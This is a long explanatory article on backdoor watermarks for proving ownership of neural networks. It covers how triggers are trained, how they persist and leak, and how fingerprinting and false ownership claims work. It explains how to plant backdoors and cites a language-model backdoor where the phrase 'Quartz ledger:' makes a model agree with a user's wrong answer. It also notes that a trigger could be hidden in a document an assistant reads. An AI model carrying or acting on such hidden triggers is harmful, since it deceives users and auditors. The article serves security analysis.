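# Backdoors planted as ownership watermarks: what they cost in security and in model audits

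## How a planted backdoor proves ownership

A backdoor watermark is a hidden behaviour that a neural network's owner trains into it to recognise copies later. The marked network handles ordinary inputs as usual but gives preset, usually wrong, answers to a few secret ones. If a competitor's product returns the same odd answers, its model was very probably derived from the owner's. The method dates from 2018, and most measurements of it come from small image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

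Owners want a watermark because a good network costs a great deal to train and almost nothing to copy. Baum (2018), in *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property*, explained that a digital signature doesn't help because it fails as soon as one bit of the file changes, and a thief can retrain a network slightly without making it less accurate. The watermark therefore has to be part of the network's behavior. A thief who runs the copy as an online service is unlikely to publish its parameters (the numbers that training sets), so the owner has to be able to detect the watermark just by sending inputs and reading outputs. This kind of test is called black-box verification.

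### The training recipe

A backdoor is a learned link between a particular input feature and a preset output. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. The trigger is the input, or the pattern added to an input, that activates the link. The target label is the preset class that a classifier returns when triggered.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described backdoors as an attack. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, changes the copies' labels to the target label, and trains the network on the mixture. Gu and colleagues first tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack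 success rate, meaning the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect, was at least 99.91%.

Their second target was a detector for US traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

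A patch of this kind has a simple formula:

x' = (1 − m) * t + m * x

Here x is the original image, t is an image that holds the trigger pattern, and x' is the result. The mask m is a grid of the same size as the image, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel disappears and the pattern's pixel takes its place; where the mask is 1, the original pixel stays. The bright-pixel trigger is thus a mask of ones with a single 0 in the corner. Values in between blend the two, so that 0.8 leaves a faint pattern over a picture that is still easy to make out. (Some authors, among them Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the mask the other way round, with 1 on the patch.)

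Training then needs no special machinery. It adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels. In their survey of the field, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that loss into two sums:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x'), y*)

The first sum runs over clean samples x with their true labels y, the second runs over altered samples x' with the target label y*, and f(x) is the network's output for x. The procedure does not distinguish the altered samples from legitimate ones. A network with spare capacity can fit both groups at once, and the result is sometimes visible inside the network. In the digit reader, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed only to detect the trigger.

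### From attack to ownership test

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues used a backdoor as a watermark for the model's owner. They gathered 100 secret abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and gave each a randomly chosen label, such as "automobile". They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on ordinary photographs and the secret images, with two secret images in each batch. They repeated this on three standard photograph collections with different numbers of classes.

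| Collection | Classes | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked | Secret images matched, unmarked | Secret images matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The marked networks memorised every secret image and lost almost no accuracy on their real task. According to Baum, this is because the owner plants the errors on inputs that nobody expects. For example, a customer who sorts photographs of cars and frogs has no reason to submit abstract art.

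Suppose, then, that an owner suspects an online service with ten classes and sends it the 100 secret images. If the service's model is unrelated, each answer agrees with the owner's list with probability 1/10, so about 10 of the 100 will match, give or take 3. (Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched 7.) A marked copy will match nearly all of them. For n images and c classes, the chance that an unrelated model reaches k matches or more is

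P = Σ C(n, j) · (1/c)^j · (1 − 1/c)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose j images out of n. With 100 images and ten classes, 21 matches already have a probability below one in a thousand, and 50 matches a probability below one in 10^23. The owner therefore does not need a perfect score. A thief could tamper with the copy until it had forgotten half of the list, and the rest would still settle the matter.

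Drawing the labels at random helps prevent a biased but unrelated network from passing the test. Such a network might classify every abstract image as a frog, but it would still match only about ten times, because only about ten of the labels on the list are "frog". Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) rely on this property and test it in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. They used 50 secret inputs, for which 14 matches suffice at the one-in-a-thousand level in a ten-class model. In 36,000 trials per dataset with unmarked models or the wrong secret list, the false-alarm rate at that level stayed between 0.014% and 0.067%. Successfully marked models averaged between 47.7 and 50 matches.

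Most of the models tested were hyperdimensional classifiers, a lightweight design that stores each class as one very long vector. Small conventional networks were included for comparison. The simplest hyperdimensional design adds up its training samples in a single pass, and when secret inputs made up 1% of the training data, its accuracy on them never rose above chance. The method needs a model that keeps correcting its mistakes during training until it learns the unusual examples.

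Adi and colleagues formalised the scheme as three algorithms. KeyGen produces the secret images and labels, Mark trains them into the model, and Verify tests whether a suspect model carries them. Verify checks that the suspect model returns the preset labels on all but a small fraction of the images, and that those labels are wrong, since any competent model would return correct ones. The owner must have chosen the images and labels before seeing the suspect model, and can show this with a cryptographic commitment (a sealed record made in advance). Otherwise anyone could query a stranger's model, record its answers and present them as a watermark.

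### Patches, lists and marked datasets

The bright pixel and the 100 abstract images are both triggers, but someone who discovers them can do very different things with each. A pattern trigger, such as a small patch, works when added to almost any input, so anyone who knows the patch can add it to a picture the network has never seen and control the answer. A fixed trigger set is a list of specific secret inputs, each of which the network has memorised with its own preset answer. Anyone who knows the list can use those inputs to get the preset answers, but experiments are needed to find out how far that knowledge helps them control answers to other inputs.

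Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *T2S* that an owner can make do with a list of inputs because the owner can send the same ones at every verification, whereas an attacker's trigger typically has to work on new inputs. Owners still use patches, however. IBM's 2018 framework, one of the first from industry, offered three types of mark, according to VentureBeat: meaningful content added to the original training data, irrelevant data samples, or noise. IBM tested all three on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and IBM manager Marc Stoecklin called them "100 percent effective".

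A dataset watermark is a set of altered training samples that give every model trained on the dataset a recognisable behaviour. The dataset's publisher can change only the samples and can't control how others train on them, so the backdoor must form during ordinary training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, stamped a line or a cross on 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and gave them all one target label. Two standard image classifiers trained on the altered dataset returned that label for more than 99% of stamped test images and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on clean ones.

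To verify ownership, Li and colleagues take 100 test images from classes other than the target and compare the probability that the suspect model assigns to the target label before and after they stamp the trigger on the images. That probability rose by 0.98 or more in models trained on the marked CIFAR-10 data and hardly changed in unrelated models. The evidence is weaker when the service reveals only its final label. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, some of the p-values (the probability of such a result by chance) were then between 0.01 and 0.02, which would be weak support for an accusation of theft.

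Everyone who trains on a marked public dataset, including the academic groups the publisher released it for, ends up with a working pattern trigger in their own model. By contrast, a mark placed directly in a model affects the people who obtain that model.

The same method has since spread beyond classifiers. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) includes an ownership mark for language models in which a rare trigger string produces a fixed reply such as "Model by TeamX". Training the mark uses 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples. For image generators, *Cert-LAS* (2026) describes private triggers, mostly rare words or odd patterns, that make the generator produce a preset output. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists two main strategies for black-box watermarking, backdoors and direct edits to what a model has stored.

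### Owner, lawful user, thief and auditor

Four parties have a stake in a marked model. The owner trained it, or compiled the dataset behind it, and holds the secret. The lawful user runs it with permission, as a paying customer or under an open licence. The thief uses it without permission and may well be a former lawful user. Baum describes the worry that a customer will pass a purchased model on to everyone else. The auditor, who either works for the lawful user or is the lawful user, inspects models for malicious backdoors before anyone relies on them.

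A thief can copy the model file, perhaps retraining it a little, or extract the model by querying it many times and training a new one on its answers. A basic backdoor watermark survives copying far better than extraction. In experiments by Poursiami and colleagues, extracted models reproduced much of the original's behaviour but carried no verifiable watermark. Mei and colleagues suggest that the network stores the unusual trigger inputs separately from the features it uses for its real task, so its answers to normal queries give the watermark little chance to pass into the copy. To address this, they simulate extraction during training and adjust the owner's model until the watermark carries over.

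The auditor's difficulty goes back to the original attack, in which Gu and colleagues imagined a user who outsources training and checks the returned model on a private set of test images. A backdoored model passes this check because the images contain no trigger, so researchers later built scanners that search for backdoors directly. With a backdoor watermark, the owner takes the place of the untrusted trainer. In Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, Beat Buesser, a security researcher at IBM, called poisoning and watermarking "two sides of the same technique", separated mainly by the goals of whoever uses it.

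Owners want a watermark to stay hidden and resist removal, but auditors consider backdoors dangerous because of those same properties. Adi and colleagues note that a user may suspect a backdoor, so their definition requires a "strong" one, which someone without the secret list cannot remove with much less effort than training a new model. They also test persistence in much the same way as researchers who study attacks. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign detector on Swedish signs and found that its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They reported this as a threat to anyone who downloads models. Adi and colleagues retrained a marked CIFAR-10 network on another photograph collection and restored its original output layer for the test. The network still matched 72% of the secret images, which they counted in the watermark's favour.

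## Three views: accept the risk, constrain the trigger, or plant nothing

Researchers disagree about whether an owner should plant a backdoor. Some accept the risk because the trigger is secret and the backdoor barely reduces accuracy. Others would keep the mark but prevent the trigger from causing errors that a stranger could exploit. A third group would plant nothing and recognise copies by behaviour the network already has. Researchers don't always stay in one group. Yiming Li, the computer scientist who led the work that stamped lines and crosses on CIFAR-10 images, has also persistently criticised such marks and co-written a paper that calls planting nothing more practical.

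### Accept the risk

Before 2018, security researchers mostly saw a network's spare capacity as a weakness because an attacker can store a backdoor in it. Adi and colleagues proposed to turn "this curse into a blessing". They require a watermark to be functionality-preserving, meaning that the marked network must be about as accurate as the unmarked one:

Pr[marked(x) = true(x)] ≈ Pr[unmarked(x) = true(x)]

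The probability runs over all inputs x that have a true label, so planted errors hardly affect it. If the marked network errs on a share ε of other inputs, then n secret images raise its total error to at most about ε + n/|D|, where |D| is the number of possible inputs. |D| is enormous even for thumbnail-sized photographs, so the second term is practically zero. Abstract images have no true label, so the network's answers to them don't count as mistakes. Measurements on image classifiers agree with the theory, even when the owner adds the mark to a finished network. In that case, accuracy was 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 73.62% on CIFAR-100, both within half a percentage point of the unmarked network.

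The watermark also depends on keeping the list of images and labels secret. Because the images and labels are random, someone who sees part of the list learns nothing about the remainder. Adi and colleagues concede that whoever sees the whole list can retrain the network to forget it, but don't consider this a drawback where a trusted judge handles the dispute. The loss they have in mind is the owner's ability to prove ownership.

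*Backdoor4Good*, by Yige Li and colleagues (a different Li), makes a more general argument about language models. In their view a backdoor is a neutral mechanism, and "intent and governance" decide whether it is a threat or a safety feature. They describe it with one formula:

output(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

T is the trigger, A checks whether the input contains it, U is the behaviour the owner wants, and f is the model's normal behaviour. The researchers trained an ownership mark that worked reliably in all four models they tested. They also trained triggers that make a model refuse harmful requests, adopt a writing style or give privileged medical answers. Their point is that an attacker's backdoor fits the same formula, with a harmful U.

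Ownership triggers are hard to govern. Yige Li and colleagues want beneficial triggers to be transparent and meaningful, and they place them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model's operator writes and its users don't see. But an ownership trigger has to stay secret, and anyone with a copy of the model can write their own system prompt. Yige Li and colleagues also call for tools that list a model's triggers, compare them with declared policies and detect unauthorised ones. Without such tools, outsiders have to trust the owner's claim that the intent was good.

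### Constrain the trigger

Critics of this view argue that the owner's intentions don't matter, because the link between trigger and answer works for anyone who knows the trigger. This criticism began as a secondary point in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, published by Li, Zhu and colleagues in December 2021. Their main complaint was that backdoor watermarks fail against thieves who train a new model from the old one. They marked an image classifier with a pattern trigger, which had an attack success rate of 98.02% in the marked network but only 3.84% in a copy made by distillation (training a new network to imitate the original's outputs). To find out why, they reconstructed triggers from both networks by optimisation. The pattern from the marked network resembled the real trigger, while the pattern from the copy did not. They then added that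 the hidden link is itself a security threat, because an adversary could use it to manipulate a deployed model.

*MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a method of verifying ownership is practical only if it is both effective and harmless. The version revised in 2025 defines a harmless method as one that adds no security risk, such as a backdoor, and says that a model trained on marked data should make similar predictions to one trained on clean data. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, October 2022) applies the idea of harmlessness to public datasets. It attributes the danger to the fixed target label, which lets an adversary choose which wrong answer the model gives, and proposes random labels instead.

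A year later, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, credited that work with first discussing harmlessness for dataset watermarks, but objected that nobody had yet defined it. They introduced the harmful degree, the share of verification inputs that the marked model gets wrong:

H = (1/N) · Σ [marked(x_i) ≠ y_i]

x_1 to x_N are the owner's verification inputs, y_i is the true label of x_i, and the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The relative harmful degree subtracts an unmarked model's error rate on the same inputs. Suppose an owner stamps a patch on 100 photographs, none of them from the target class, and the marked model returns the target label for 99. Then H is 0.99. If an unmarked model misclassifies 7 of the stamped photographs, the relative harmful degree is 0.92.

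H counts every error, whether or not anyone can steer it. A ten-class model that answers stamped images at random still gets about nine in ten wrong, so random labels lower H only to about 0.9. Guo, Li and colleagues therefore conclude that no backdoor watermark can be truly harmless, because it always works by making the model fail on inputs that an ordinary model would get right. H also requires true labels, so it suits stamped photographs much better than abstract images.

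The definition appeared at the NDSS Symposium, a major security conference, in 2025, in *Explanation as a Watermark*. Shao, Li and colleagues call a mark harmless if the marked model performs about as well as its unmarked version on both the trigger set and ordinary data, and if the mark plants no pattern that can set off malicious predictions. Their own method doesn't change the model's answers and instead embeds the mark in an explanation of them.

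The 2018 functionality-preserving requirement from Adi and colleagues averages over all possible inputs, so a few planted errors barely affect the result. The NDSS definition tests the trigger inputs separately and counts only those errors in that test. This stricter test seems more sensible for a pattern trigger. Stamped images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a model with a patch trigger easily passes the 2018 requirement, yet anyone who has the patch can cause an error on any ordinary photograph by adding it. The choice is less clear for a fixed set of abstract images, which users have no reason to submit.

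All of these works argue from the mechanism, not from a known case of misuse. *MOVE* acknowledges that harmlessness has a drawback. A model with no abnormal predictions can't be identified from its final labels alone, so the owner needs at least its output probabilities.

### Plant nothing

Fingerprinting avoids the dispute about triggers because the owner never changes the model. Two networks trained separately for the same task make different mistakes and have slightly different boundaries between classes, and a copy has the same peculiarities as the original. The owner looks for inputs that reveal them and checks whether a suspect model responds to those inputs the same way.

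Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, divide the black-box methods into two types. One uses adversarial examples, inputs with a slight alteration that makes a network err. If the suspect makes the same mistake as the owner's model on each of them, the owner claims it as a copy. The other type compares some measurement f of the two models' outputs over a set X of test inputs, and reports a copy if the average distance is small enough:

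(1/|X|) · Σ dist(f[owner(x)], f[suspect(x)]) ≤ τ

Shao, Zhu and colleagues, who include Yiming Li, consider fingerprinting arguably more practical than watermarking because it can't damage the model.

The most detailed recent case for planting nothing is a paper on language models from August 2026, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. In it, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an owner can't watermark a model that has already been released or leaked, but can still fingerprint it. Their method starts with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the owner's model answers B and gives D a very low probability. The owner searches for a short prefix to the question, often gibberish, that makes the model answer D. The search swaps one word fragment after another, using only the owner's model and leaving its parameters unchanged. The owner keeps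 20 such prompts, sends them to a suspect service and counts how often it returns the recorded letter. An unreadable reply counts as a miss.

To decide which prompts to keep, Wu and colleagues define a source-model counterfactual margin. If q is the probability that the owner's model gives the target letter, its log-odds are L = log(q / (1 − q)), and the margin is

Γ = min(L with the prefix, −L without it)

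A margin of 2 means the target letter has a probability of at most 11.9% before the prefix and at least 88.1% after it. Both limits matter, since a letter the model was already likely to give would prove nothing.

Descendants of the model should largely follow the prefix because fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes behaviour only a little near these prompts. Let ε_D be the most log-odds that a descendant loses, and ε_I the most that an unrelated model gains from the prefix. The method is sure to separate the two groups, on average, if 2Γ > ε_D + ε_I. If ε_D is 2.97 and ε_I is 3.98, values that covered 90% of measured cases, the condition holds when the margin Γ exceeds about 3.48. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a larger margin isn't always better, because the strongest prefixes began to sway unrelated models too.

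Wu and colleagues tested four small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, against pools of 19 to 25 models each. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen descendant (or the original) scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.9861, compared with 0.9128, 0.8880 and 0.7931 for three earlier fingerprinting methods. The last three columns of the table show how many of the 20 target letters the models returned in a separate diagnostic pool.

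| Protected model | AUC | AUC of best rival | Original | Descendants, mean | Unrelated models, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 1.0000 | 0.9722 | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama3-8B Base | 0.9444 | 0.8241 | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0000 | 0.8906 | 60% | 43% | 16% |

The ranking is excellent, but the evidence against any single suspect can be thin. An average Llama3 descendant matches about 9 of 20 letters, and a model guessing among four options would match 9 or more about 4% of the time. By contrast, Adi and colleagues' marked classifiers matched all 100 secret images. Through a commercial service, the original Llama3-8B Instruct returned 29.4% of the target letters, while three unrelated models returned between 0% and 11.8%. The AUC in that test was 1.000, but that is little guide to how convincing the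 gap would be in court.

The method did better at recognising copies trained on another model's answers, where basic backdoor watermarks tend to fail. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on 2,472 answers from Mistral-7B, and the AUC for recognising it rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 after. This result comes from a single copy, but the three rival methods scored 0.50 or less on it.

Fingerprints must also be kept secret. When an attacker obtained half of the prompts and retrained the model on them, its match rate on those prompts fell to zero. Versions that scatter the prefix through the question kept a match rate of at least 70% on prompts that had not leaked. A leak leaves the owner with less evidence, as it would with a trigger list. It also reveals a few prompts that mislead the model, but these exploit weaknesses the model already had. Preparing one prompt took about 20 minutes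 of computation, or nearly seven hours for a set of 20.

Defenders of watermarks reply that fingerprints lead to accusations against the wrong people. Some fingerprints do this even when nobody cheats. Dataset inference, for example, looks for traces of the owner's training data in a suspect model. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested it on image classifiers of different designs trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10, and it flagged all of them as stolen, with p-values between 10^−7 and 10^−4.

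Dishonest owners are a bigger problem. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that works because an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. The accuser prepares images that push many networks towards the same wrong labels, then registers the images and labels with a timestamp. A competitor later trains a model independently, and it returns the registered labels. The judge finds that the registration predates the competitor's model and that both parties' models return those labels, so the claim succeeds.

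This attack also works against watermarks. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 methods (11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints), tested five of them, and made false claims succeed against all five, including Adi and colleagues' watermarking scheme. Their targets were image classifiers, including the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. A chance match with a fixed trigger set is very unlikely if the owner drew the images and labels at random, but a timestamp proves only when the owner made the list, not how. A judge can demand a higher match rate, though this also helps real thieves, who can alter a copy until it falls below the threshold.

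*FIT-Print* describes the reverse trick for fingerprints that compare outputs. The accuser registers images that every competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence, so that independent models look alike. With one method, on a collection of dog photographs, this cut the average distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. With a second method, the distance also fell but stayed above that of real copies.

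Shao, Li and colleagues add in *Explanation as a Watermark* that a fingerprint can't contain the owner's identity, so it may show that two models are related without showing who owns them. *FIT-Print*, which shares several authors with that paper, largely solves this problem. The owner registers a string of bits as a signature, then adjusts the test inputs until the model's responses match it. In the experiments, this method stopped every false claim and still recognised every reused model. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, consider only the suspect a possible cheat. But their strongest prefixes also influence unrelated models, so a dishonest owner might produce such prefixes on purpose.

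### Five questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk a user should bear for an owner's benefit. The rest depends on facts:

1. What does someone gain by learning the trigger? A leaked list of abstract images may give control over those images only, or over ordinary inputs as well.
2. Does an owner have to disclose the trigger to prove ownership? If so, the secrecy that makes the risk acceptable may end with the first lawsuit.
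3. Do backdoor scanners flag ownership marks? A lawful user could end up rejecting a sound model, or else trusting a scanner that overlooks a working backdoor.
4. Can an auditor who has found a backdoor tell whether an owner or an attacker planted it? The claim that intent decides is of little use to an auditor who can't establish the intent.
5. Does a mark still prove anything once its trigger can do no harm? Constraining the trigger is worthwhile only if enough evidence survives to convince a judge who sees nothing but the suspect model's outputs.

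## What someone gains by learning the trigger

Anyone who learns a pattern trigger can force one particular answer on almost any input. A fixed trigger set is much less useful to an attacker because it works only on the listed inputs and close variants of them. The usual warning that a revealed watermark is a ready-made attack therefore applies far more to pattern triggers than to fixed sets. The evidence on misuse is experimental, and most of it concerns small image classifiers.

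### One label on any input, or any label on a few

The broadest measurements of pattern triggers come from the 2022 dataset-watermarking work of Yiming Li and colleagues. They stamped lines and crosses on photographs, and also tested a faint version of each pattern, blended in at 20% strength. They marked text by adding a word or sentence, and graphs (networks of linked points, such as scientists who have worked together) by adding a cluster of points. They altered 10% of the training data each time. Each range in the table covers two neural network designs and at least two triggers.

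| Data | Classes | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | Solid line or cross | 99.58–100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | Faint line or cross | 94.43–99.99% |
| ImageNet subset | 200 | Solid line or cross | 95.87–99.99% |
| ImageNet subset | 200 | Faint line or cross | 82.77–96.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | Word or sentence | 99.80–100% |
| DBpedia texts | 14 | Word or sentence | 99.89–100% |
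| COLLAB research networks | 3 | Added cluster | 99.40–100% |
| Reddit networks | 5 | Added cluster | 99.80–100% |

At these rates the finder needs no skill and hardly any computing power. But the finder can't choose the label, because the owner fixed it during training. In these experiments it was the class halfway down the list. If the model reads traffic signs, a trigger that makes every sign register as a speed limit could cause a crash at a junction, while one that makes every sign register as a stop sign would mostly cause needless braking.

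The gain is also smaller than it looks, because an attacker can fool many classifiers without any trigger. In their work on false ownership claims, Liu and colleagues slightly altered images to make a CIFAR-10 classifier give a chosen wrong label. They had no access to the classifier, and its design and training data differed from those of their own network. This worked for 69.3% of the images, and for 87.6% in a similar test on ten ImageNet classes. But they first had to train eight to ten helper networks, and each set of 100 images then took 14 to 19 minutes of computation. A pattern trigger is more reliable, needs no computation for each image, and can work as a sticker on a real object, as the Post-it on the stop sign did.

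A fixed trigger set gives the finder a different kind of control. Adi and colleagues define a backdoored model by two conditions, where ε is a small error rate:

Pr[marked(x) ≠ true(x)] ≤ ε, for x outside the trigger set

Pr[marked(x) ≠ preset(x)] ≤ ε, for x in the trigger set

If a watermark uses 100 abstract images and ten classes, a leaked list of the images and their labels contains about ten images for each label. Someone who has the list can make the network return any label, but only by submitting one of those images. This is of little use to someone who wants a particular road sign misread. It matters more where a system acts on the label alone. If a door opens whenever a classifier returns "authorised", one listed image with that label will open it.

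The two conditions don't rule out control over close variants, since a few extra errors barely change an average over all other inputs. A slightly cropped or brightened copy of a listed image will probably get the same label. Laying a listed image faintly over a road sign is less likely to make the network give the sign that image's label. The network learned each picture whole, and the pictures that share a label have nothing else in common, so training gave it no general feature to associate with that label. This is a reason to expect little transfer, but an owner who relies on that should test it.

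Some lists are less safe than this. Liu and colleagues describe a watermarking scheme in which all the listed images can come from the same class and carry the same secret mask. The network can then learn the mask instead of the individual pictures, so a leaked list may amount to a leaked pattern trigger.

Critics who argue that backdoor watermarks are harmful usually mean pattern triggers, particularly those planted in datasets. Yiming Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both make this argument, and the survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats their warning. According to *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023), a model trained on such data learns to treat the trigger as a critical feature of the target class, so the trigger works on new inputs. This reasoning does not automatically apply to a watermark made of 100 unrelated images with random labels.

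In language models, the gain depends mostly on what the trigger makes the model do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a harmful case, a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead, with an attack success rate near 1.00. Accuracy without the phrase stays at about 0.88. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers. Someone who learns one of these gains almost nothing, because it only makes the model continue an English prompt in another language, which it does up to 99% of the time.

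Neither of these is an ownership mark, but a trigger that produces a fixed reply such as "Model by TeamX" seems closer to the Gaperon case. Someone who finds the trigger can make the model print its maker's name. At worst, they may be able to hide the trigger in a document that someone else's assistant will read, so that the assistant returns the ownership message instead of an answer. That would be a nuisance, sometimes a serious one, but the finder still would not control what the model tells people.

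### One leak reaches every copy

An owner can't reset a leaked trigger like a password, because the model's response to it is stored in the parameters of every copy. A vendor with a thousand customers would have to repair the model and replace all thousand copies, including those that customers have since retrained. Retraining does not reliably remove the mark, which is partly why owners chose backdoors. A vendor could limit the damage by planting a different trigger for each customer, but each would require a separate round of training.

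A leaked dataset trigger works more widely, including in models the publisher has never seen. The results in the first table cover six network designs, two for each kind of data, and the publisher's trigger worked in all of them. Lawful users who are affected get no benefit from the mark and may not know it exists.

Dataset triggers are also hard to keep secret, since the publisher distributes thousands of examples. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Zhiying Li, Zhi Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to pick out the marked images in CIFAR-10 by looking for unusual high-frequency detail. Their detector was more than 99% accurate for five of six watermarking methods. It scored 90.2% on the sixth, which uses solid patches that a person can see without a detector. The 90.2% is hard to interpret because only 10% of the images carried a mark, so a detector that flagged nothing would be correct for 90%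 of the full dataset.

A lawful user or a thief can run the same check, discard the marked images and train a clean model. If a thief does this, the publisher has no evidence. Using only trusted training resources, as the paper on untargeted watermarks advises, doesn't help people avoid this backdoor, because the trusted publisher planted it.

### Other patterns that also work

A marked network often responds to patterns that its owner never used, an effect called trigger generalisation, so someone might exploit the mark without learning the actual trigger. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, measured the effect and then tried to reduce it. They wanted to test tools that highlight which parts of an image led to a prediction. If a network is known to react to one small square, a good tool should highlight that square,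 but the test fails if the network has learned to react to a wider range of patterns.

Researchers trained an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and another on German traffic signs, each with a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They then searched each network for other small patterns that forced the target label, starting from 1,000 random points. They kept a substitute if its loss was less than 1.5 times that of the real trigger, meaning it worked nearly as well or better. Many substitutes were far from the corner, and some had a much lower loss than the real trigger.

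These substitute triggers were found by optimisation, with full access to the network. Guessing a trigger doesn't work. When Yiming Li and colleagues tested their marked image classifiers with a line or cross other than the one used in training, the probability of the target label changed by about 0.001 or less. Trigger generalisation therefore helps people who have a copy of the model much more than people who can only send it queries. Ordinary networks have similar weak spots, so the watermark may not be the cause of some of the substitutes.

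To narrow the effect, Ya and colleagues repeat two steps throughout training. They first search for the most effective substitute that overlaps little with the real trigger. Then they update the network to reduce a loss with three parts:

loss = L(f(x), y) + L(f(x with trigger), y\*) + L(f(x with substitute), y)

Here y is the true label and y\* is the target label. An ordinary backdoor also has the first two parts, and the third teaches the network to ignore the substitute. The table gives the share of effective substitutes that overlap substantially with the real trigger, so a higher share means a narrower mark. Its ranges cover three search methods.

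| Data | Mark | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Substitutes close to the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.73% | 97.39% | 10.3–42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narrowed | 78.33% | 93.68% | 83.3–100% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 97.57% | 94.52% | 83.4–89.5% |
| Traffic signs | Narrowed | 93.89% | 90.17% | 85.0–100% |

The average distance between the substitutes and the real trigger fell by a factor of 65 to 173 on CIFAR-10, depending on the search method. The gain was smaller on traffic signs because most substitutes were already close to the trigger. A simpler method that penalised substitutes by their distance from the trigger worked on traffic signs but roughly doubled the distance on CIFAR-10.

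Losing 13 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 would ruin a commercial product, though Ya and colleagues call the loss mild because they don't intend to deploy these networks. A larger trigger of 5 × 5 pixels reduced the loss, giving a clean accuracy of 87.81%, and every substitute found was still close to the real trigger. Narrowing doesn't protect against a leak, because someone who knows the real square can still force the target label more than 90% of the time.

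Findings conflict on whether a backdoor in a language model needs its exact trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports on a model with the trigger phrase "tell me seriously". The attack success rate dropped sharply when the prompt contained only the word "seriously" from that phrase, regardless of its position. The same paper notes that image classifiers often respond to part of a trigger. But in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words quite different from the original triggers also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position made little difference.

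The type of backdoor may explain the conflict. The second paper's triggers produce harmful answers by making a dangerous request resemble an innocent one inside the model, and many words might have that effect. An ownership message is a much more specific output, so fewer words would probably trigger it by accident, but neither paper tested a backdoor that produces an ownership message.

### Turning the trigger against its owner

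A leaked trigger can also weaken the owner's evidence. Liu and colleagues list three ways to forge a watermark: recover the existing mark and claim it, add a new mark, or extract a fake one that acts like the real one. Adi and colleagues call adding a new mark "ownership piracy" and report that one version of their scheme resists it, because the new mark can be told apart from the original or easily removed.

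Zhiying Li and colleagues tested the third way on dataset watermarks. They imagine a company that has been accused, correctly, of training a model on a watermarked public dataset without permission. The company recovers the watermark from the dataset and trains a small generator to produce a different-looking pattern with the same effect. It then tells the judge that this pattern is the genuine watermark. To be convincing, the forged pattern must trigger the company's model as reliably as the original does and must not change an unmarked model's answers.

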